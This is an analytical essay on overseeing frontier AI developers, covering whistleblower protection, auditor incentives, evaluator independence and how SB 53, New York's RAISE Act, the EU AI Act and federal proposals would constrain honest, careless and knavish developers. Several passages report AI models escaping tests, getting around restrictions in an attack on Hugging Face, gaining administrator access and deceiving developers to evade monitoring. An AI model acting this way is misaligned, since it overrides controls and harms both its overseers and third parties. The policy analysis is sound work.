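
### Staff who know and staff who leave

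A company's employees are the most likely to know whether it noticed a problem and what it decided to do. They can supply the best evidence for telling a knave from a careless developer, but only if they can speak without risking too much.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

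The protection is narrow. The danger must be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI engineer who had complained in May that models were escaping from their tests might have struggled to show that the danger met this standard. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something illegal, and neither law makes it safe to talk to a journalist.

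Companies can also use money to stop former staff from criticising them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Exit agreements are one of the easier signals to check, because an overseer can ask to see them. A developer that includes such clauses may have something to hide, but some lawyers put them in every contract out of habit.

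Resigning in protest is more convincing than complaining, because the employee gives up a salary and often shares. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the risk from current models to be low. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's character, since Hubinger apparently shared much of his fear and stayed.

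David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". He was unusually well placed to know how the reports compared with what staff had found. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). "Broken" could describe a company that ignores warnings on purpose or one too disorganised to act on them. An overseer would learn more by asking Robinson which findings, if any, were left out of the published reports, and who left them out.

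Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). Mass departures could put pressure on a developer that needs scarce researchers, and former employees can speak more freely. But they could also remove the people most likely to report a problem. Suppose ten employees know that their company is hiding an incident. Five are conscientious and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, while the other five each have a 5% chance. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them reports it. If the five conscientious employees have left, the chance falls to 23%.

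Employees who leave can describe what they saw, but their knowledge soon goes out of date when a company releases a new model every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff, but auditors would learn less at a company whose most worried employees had left. A regulator could recover some of this information by interviewing safety staff as they leave, with a legal guarantee that no exit agreement applies to what they tell it. It would also notice if several people resigned from the same team within a few weeks, and could send an inspector to find out why.

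## Are auditors and regulators better motivated than developers?

Auditors and regulators vary in motives and competence as much as developers do. An inspector sent to find out why people are resigning has to want the answer and be able to recognise it. One inspector may report what she finds even if she loses a friend or a contract over it, another may be hoping for a job at the company, and a third may not know what to look for. Oversight based on suspicion of developers therefore needs some way to check the overseers too.

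### The same motives on both sides

James Buchanan and other economists of the "public choice" school insisted on assuming the same motives in government as in business. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, explains that they were objecting to colleagues who showed that selfish companies produced bad results, then proposed a remedy that relied on selfless officials. That comparison favoured government before anyone looked at the evidence. People make the same mistake about AI when they picture greedy executives and public-spirited inspectors, or conscientious engineers and power-hungry bureaucrats.

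Brennan accepts the demand only on average. In experiments, between a third and a half of people cooperate even when selfishness would earn them more, so some people must be more public-spirited than others. But it is hard to put these people in charge, because a selfish person who wants power has good reason to imitate them. Brennan therefore assumes that nobody can pick them out in advance, and argues that people no better than the rest can still usefully judge others under certain conditions.

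A game he describes suggests one such condition. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then reward the trust and receive 2 points, or exploit it and receive 3. The second player will reward the trust only if her guilt would outweigh the 1 point she gains by exploiting it. If she instead judges a dispute between two strangers for a fixed fee, she gains nothing from a dishonest verdict, so even a weak conscience is enough to keep her honest. An engineer whose shares will rise sharply when a model is released needs a strong conscience to report a flaw, while an evaluator on a fixed salary can manage with a much weaker one. This advantage comes from the evaluator's position, and she loses it if her next contract depends on pleasing the company.

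### When guards can watch each other

If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) described several ways to end it. A few people, whom he called intervenors, are honest and have the power or standing to discourage corruption below them. Voters can stand at the top of the chain, because they can dismiss officials who fail to control their subordinates. Ambition can also lead officials to expose corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up, until senior judicial officials organised a sting that advanced their own careers.

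Three guards can also check one another in a circle. The first guards the treasure and checks the third, the second checks the first, and the third checks the second. Hurwicz said this works if being watched makes a guard truthful. That is a large assumption, because three guards who share the treasure have no reason to report one another. Farrant and Paganelli find a similar idea in Hume, for whom two knaves are better than one because each checks the other, but that too requires their interests to conflict.

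Adding evaluators helps little unless they depend on different people. For example, if three evaluators each have a 20% chance of hiding a bad result, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three hide it is 0.8%. If all three would hide it for the same reason, such as fear of losing access to the same company, the chance stays at 20%.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on overseers' incentives comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required many factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

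Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
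- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit, and many auditors had probably not measured carefully. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

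The plants' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Those polluters had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator could close them.

Some audit firms worked in both groups. The same firm tended to report honestly when the researchers had assigned and paid it, and to keep misreporting when the plant had hired it. This difference is hard to explain by the auditors' characters, and it suggests that replacing them with people of better character would have achieved less than changing who hired them.

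Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. However, Gujarat already had rules limiting how long an auditor could serve the same plant and the power to disqualify auditors who lied, but neither had stopped false reports. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

### What would work with five developers

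The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge each frontier developer a fee and pay evaluators from the proceeds, so that no evaluator's income depended on a particular client. The law would have to require developers to contribute, because otherwise a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

Random assignment is harder but still useful. Suppose there are six qualified evaluators and an annual draw decides which one examines each developer. An evaluator then has a one-in-six chance of being assigned the same company the next year, whatever its report says. The draw would be less random in practice, because some evaluators specialise in biology or hacking and others would have to withdraw over conflicts of interest. Evaluators would also meet every developer within a few years, and the draw wouldn't stop them from hoping for a job at one.

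Back-checks would need the most adaptation. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure roughly the same smoke. A second evaluator of an AI model would need the same version, the same tools and the records of the first test, so developers would have to preserve all of these. Even then, two honest teams might disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so it would be safer to pay evaluators for finding flaws planted in advance than for "accuracy".

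None of this would reduce danger unless somebody acted on the reports. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because honest audits went to an agency that could shut the plants down.

### Who hires AI's evaluators

AI evaluation in 2026 looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded" evaluators. OpenAI chose all four, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months earlier the company had published the areas it wanted outsiders to test and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it makes much less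 sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

Anthropic has given METR access and has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So Accenture has reasons unrelated to evaluation to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and Anthropic could lose a major customer if the relationship went wrong. The funding problem remains, although Anthropic deserves credit for pointing it out itself.

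Access matters more than payment in Transluce's study of OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will take no money for the six-week study, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be independent of OpenAI's managers but is not independent of OpenAI itself.

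According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and has secured the right to explain the limits on its work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. For example, none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

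These limits make it hardest to catch a dishonest company, because it can omit from the list the conversations and messages it would want to hide. They matter less with a careless company that is happy to be corrected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

Evaluators who want to work with a developer again have a reason to be tactful. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators have said to her that they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in" (republished in Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, because an evaluator that takes no fee still needs access to do its work, attract donors and recruit staff.

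### Husbands, donors and former colleagues

Critics also complain about evaluators' personal ties, and some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

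In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broadest version of this complaint. He traces money from billionaires who invested in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and says staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies.

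In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for gaps in AEF-1, an independence standard written by an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. He notes that its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose investments by a rival of the company they are evaluating, but doesn't expressly forbid the rival from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

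METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have built these models are well suited to examine them. This argument has some merit, because a government that barred everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer would lose much of the available expertise and might end up with honest evaluators who missed the danger.

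Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed a finding. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence of independence. The two kinds of tie may bias evaluators in opposite directions, but the errors will not reliably cancel out. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic might play down its failings, whereas one who joined effective altruism out of fear of AI might exaggerate them. The second bias may be safer where a catastrophe is possible, but it could lead an evaluator to neglect ordinary harms such as fraud.

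Past employment seems less worrying than a job offer, because someone who has left a company and sold her shares has little to gain from flattering it. The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. An outsider probably would if an assessor were negotiating a job with the company. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluator could likewise let such a person explain how a company's systems work while someone else writes the conclusions. Barring assessors from taking a job at the company for, say, a year afterwards would deal with job offers.

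### Capture by companies and by governments

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied this argument to AI in 2025 when he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Axios reports that he used the same phrase about the laws Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026.

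A rule can protect large companies without mentioning them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Whether a law has this effect depends on whom it covers. A law that applies only to the largest developers imposes a cost that smaller rivals escape, so it would be a poor way to exclude them. Amodei may want regulation because he fears a catastrophe, because it would help his company, or both. Even if his motives were entirely selfish, the rule might still be a good one. Buchanan's demand for symmetry also applies to critics such as Sacks, a venture capitalist, since investors in AI may gain from lighter rules.

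Officials can also come to side with the industry they regulate without intending to, particularly when they keep dealing with the same few companies and perhaps hope to work for them. A government may also not want strict oversight. Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to find ways to police itself, and quotes an official who said that worried companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

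The opposite danger is that a government uses safety powers for other purposes. An official who can block a model's release could demand that the model criticise the president less, or that the developer drop its limits on military use. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the power to block releases would have given the government a much stronger threat than cancelling a contract.

America's tax authorities faced a similar demand in September 1972. John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave the tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of the president's political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Both men were intervenors in Hurwicz's sense. The country was lucky that they held those jobs, and an AI law should not depend on the same luck.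 The law could list the dangers that justify blocking a model and leave the model's political opinions off that list.

Narrow powers can leave some dangers unaddressed, because nobody can list every danger of a new technology. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article on the website of the research group GovAI, discusses supervision by regulators whose staff can demand information and have wide discretion, sometimes with little accountability. It argues that governments should use such supervision only where nothing else would work, and that frontier AI is one of those cases.

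A second Gujarat experiment by the same four economists, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), gives some support to discretion. The regulator doubled its inspections of some plants but had to choose the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The economists estimated that inspections the officials chose themselves reduced pollution about three times as much as random ones, because the officials knew where to look. The officials used their judgement fairly well even though they worked in a system full of false audits. An AI regulator would have so few companies to visit that it would need discretion mainly for deciding what to examine.

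### Overseers who cannot keep up

Most overseers may lack the staff or skill for the job. The American government's main AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI works with developers by agreement and has relied on them to provide models voluntarily. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, while Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on one partnership, with Accenture.

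The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, on helping companies adopt AI or on other parts of the law. To use the threat of fines well, the office needs engineers who can tell a weak safety test from a strong one, and the companies pay them far more than governments usually do.

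An outside evaluator can fill some of these gaps, but somebody in government still has to understand its report, or officials will depend on the evaluator as completely as they once depended on the company. England's overstretched hospital inspectorate was similarly dependent on what others reported when it praised Mid Staffordshire. Funding doesn't guarantee skill, but an agency without enough of it has to accept most of what it reads without checking.

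A weak agency is also easier for industry to capture. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in American waters. It also collected billions of dollars in payments from the drilling companies. A presidential commission found that its inspectors had too little training. In 2008 one inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, and reported no violations. Because of that conflict of interest, nobody can say whether a more disinterested inspector would have found any. The government's inspector general published the case only after the explosion.

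### Guarding the guards

The usual safeguards deal with different faults in an overseer, and some work poorly in a small industry.

| Safeguard | Effect on a knavish overseer | Effect on a careless overseer | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several overseers | One can expose another, if they depend on different people | One may catch another's mistake, or assume the other has checked | Few organisations have the expertise |
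| Rotation | Disrupts cosy relationships | Brings a fresh view but loses experience | Each new team has to learn the company's systems |
| Published reasons | Makes a favour or a grudge harder to defend | Lets outsiders find errors | Some evidence would help attackers or rivals |
| Review by courts | Can overturn an abuse of power | Can reject a decision that officials cannot explain | Judges work slowly and may defer to officials on technical questions |
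| Penalties for false audits | Make lying expensive, if someone repeats the tests | Do little, and may encourage vague reports | It is hard to prove a lie when experts disagree |

Courts offer the best protection against a vindictive government, because the company has a strong reason to sue. They help much less when a government is too lenient, because a developer will not challenge an approval it should never have received, and a member of the public may have no right to. Publishing the reasons for an approval would help, since a rival evaluator or a journalist could question them. But companies can limit what is published, as they did with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where the participants approved which non-public information METR disclosed. A government could instead let an official with no stake in the company decide what has to stay secret, and give the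 full reasons to a second overseer.

Penalties should distinguish an evaluator that invents a result from one that honestly misses a danger. If both could lose their licence, evaluators would avoid the hardest tests or write reports too vague to be wrong. A large fine might also bankrupt a small nonprofit and leave the remaining evaluators with too much work. Repeating a sample of tests and publishing any differences in the results would be gentler, and would expose careless evaluators as well as dishonest ones.

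Rotating individual inspectors works better than rotating whole organisations. An agency could keep a few specialists on each company for several years but change the report's signatory more often. CAISI's current budget would make it difficult to employ enough specialists for this, even with only one team for each frontier developer.

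## How current AI laws and proposals would work against each kind of developer

The laws that now cover frontier AI need few specialists, because they mostly leave developers to assess and report their own risks. California's SB 53 set the pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 does not require annual outside audits or a "kill switch" for shutting models down, both of which Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required.

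### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on companies that also earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten topics, including how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. The law sets no standard for any of these topics. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

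Each time it releases a new frontier model, the company has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

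All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
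- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

If a thief copied the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, SB 53 would not require a report until somebody got hurt.

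The law gives fairly strong protection to the few whistleblowers it covers. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

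The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large developers. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. An earlier article by Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), links the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

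### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

Wiener built SB 53 on the work of an expert group that Newsom had convened. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he described its approach as "trust, but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Supporters of SB 53 expect it to ease this problem by producing evidence. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results. Public bodies then check those disclosures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

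So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires no audits or inspections, and companies write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives. If a company leaves out a test that reflects badly on it, officials may have no reason to ask about it. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

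### What each kind of developer would do under SB 53

A saint would find most of SB 53 easy to follow, since it would publish the required information anyway. The main difficulty is that the law penalizes developers for breaking their commitments without requiring those commitments to be strong. If a saint promises to have outsiders test every model and misses one, it has broken the law, while a rival that promised only to "consider" outside tests has not. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A saint's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less.

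A knavish developer can easily obey the law by writing a vague framework, running easy tests and reporting no incidents until somebody is injured. Lying is riskier, because an employee may tell the attorney general. Even then, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, too little to deter a company that could gain tens of millions by shipping early.

Having to write procedures down may help a careless developer, because somebody has to ask who would respond to an incident. But the 15 days for reporting an incident begin only when the company discovers it, and the law sets no standard for how well the company has to look. A company that monitors its models badly will therefore report fewer incidents.

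A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company wrote itself. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model at that level of risk without the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded that the safeguards apply only if a model can also work alone for long periods, but accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". An honest company can easily write an unclear rule by accident, but a dishonest one could write it on purpose and offer the same defence.

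### The attack that nobody had to report

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, although most people would expect an incident law to cover such an attack.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's models had got around the company's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. The attack happened during a test, though not one designed to see whether models would break into a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because a limited intrusion falls far short of mass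 injury.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials would need the details of an incident to settle these questions, and a report is supposed to provide those details. Even a company that did report would have to give little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualified. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, and would give an agency power to refine the rules and to investigate.

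OpenAI chose to disclose its part in the attack. A knave in its position could apparently have kept quiet without breaking SB 53, and a careless developer that never traced the attack to its own models certainly could have. The law had no effect in the case where it mattered most, although it may have encouraged good habits inside the companies that outsiders can't see.

### California sues under older laws

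California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since relied on broader powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that his office is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with state law. He sued in November, and the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on SB 53's list of incidents.

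Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control when it had removed their safeguards and was not monitoring them properly. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, and that agents once gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If SB 53 had required a report each time and OpenAI had made none, the fines could have totaled roughly $80 million, at a maximum of $1 million each.

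Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which could describe either a knave or a careless developer. He may not need to decide which for a public nuisance claim, because a court can order a company to stop endangering people whatever its motive. Motive is likely to matter more if the court has to set a penalty.

He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A knave would do this, but so would many companies whose lawyers expected to be in court within weeks. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A saint watching the case could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

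### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

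The higher fine for repeat offences is a small step towards an enforcement pyramid, and a dedicated office could give a careless developer somebody to ask for advice. But California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York's shorter deadline will apply to very few events. A knave that would keep a near miss secret in California can do the same in the other two states.

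Arnold and Llerena find another weakness in some of the state laws, which restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use. The federal government is best placed to respond to a threat to national security, so they worry that an important warning could stay in a state agency with little power to act on it.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. For example, companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days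 of learning of it, whether or not anyone is injured.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. It said that during that first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. This resembles starting with trust and escalating, except that the Commission became stricter on a fixed date rather than in response to evidence of bad conduct.

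The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times the fine for one violation in California. A knave would have to take that seriously, provided the office has enough engineers to recognise a weak test.

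A careless developer also gets more guidance than it does in California. However, the Act's duties cover models that a company places on the European market, and they apply less clearly to models that it only tests or uses internally. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. A conscientious developer would probably lose some time to paperwork, mostly for tests it would have run anyway.

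### Voluntary review in Washington

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The federal review of frontier models, which dates from June 2026, is voluntary. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in early October companies were also beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

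A saint would take part in a voluntary review, and might learn from government experts about threats it did not know of. A careless developer would benefit too, but might neglect to sign up. A knave would take part while the results made it look good and withdraw when they did not, as companies could in the early years of Responsible Care. The government could learn something from a knave's refusal, but only if all the other developers had agreed to be examined.

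Some state legislators are also seeking voluntary measures while they wait for stronger laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and colleagues from New York and Illinois asked the leading developers to agree to an industry-wide safety pact. Such a pact would raise the same antitrust concerns as the companies' own calls to slow down.

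### Proposals with and without the power to block

Several proposals would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, according to Mission Local. But after the attack on Hugging Face, the company asked for a stronger SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes. OpenAI's federal blueprint would make testing of frontier models mandatory but would not let the government block a release.

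Mandatory testing would help a careless developer most, because an outside tester may find a danger that the company has missed, and a company that means well will usually act on it without being forced to. In August OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had crossed the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. But a developer with bad motives could see a bad result, decide that the publicity would hurt it less than a delay, and release the model. The tests might also miss the danger. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

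Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough, and that the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports, have at least one independent evaluator review them, and protect their whole development environment against internal and external threats. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic also wants safeguards against officials misusing the power to block models, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong.

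This would constrain a knave much better than SB 53 does. Its main gap is that the blocking power covers deployment but not internal use. The security requirements might have prevented OpenAI's models from escaping, but nobody could have used the blocking power to stop OpenAI from testing a model it had no immediate plans to release.

Dario Amodei's November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would largely close this gap. It would also let the government block risky training, place evaluators inside the companies, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find what a careless developer has overlooked. It would also delay a saint whose model is safe, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may resent that. But the saint would not fall behind by complying,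 because its rivals would have to wait too.

Two other federal proposals differ mainly in who does the checking. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would use licensed private verifiers, much as Ball suggests. These could hire experts more quickly than a government agency could, but if developers choose their own verifier, a knave will look for a lenient one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have the government examine frontier models itself. Developers then couldn't choose their examiner, but the agency would need enough staff to do the work.

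California may act before Congress does. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill that would put "speed limits" on AI development. The limits would affect well-meaning and unscrupulous developers alike, but how well they worked against unscrupulous ones would depend on whether officials could measure how fast a company was developing AI.

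### Which developer each regime handles worst

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Handles worst | Provision responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Knave | It writes its own framework, and a breach costs at most $1 million |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Knave | The definition of an incident, which lets it keep most near misses secret |
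| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Careless | Duties attach to models on the market, so a badly run internal test may escape them |
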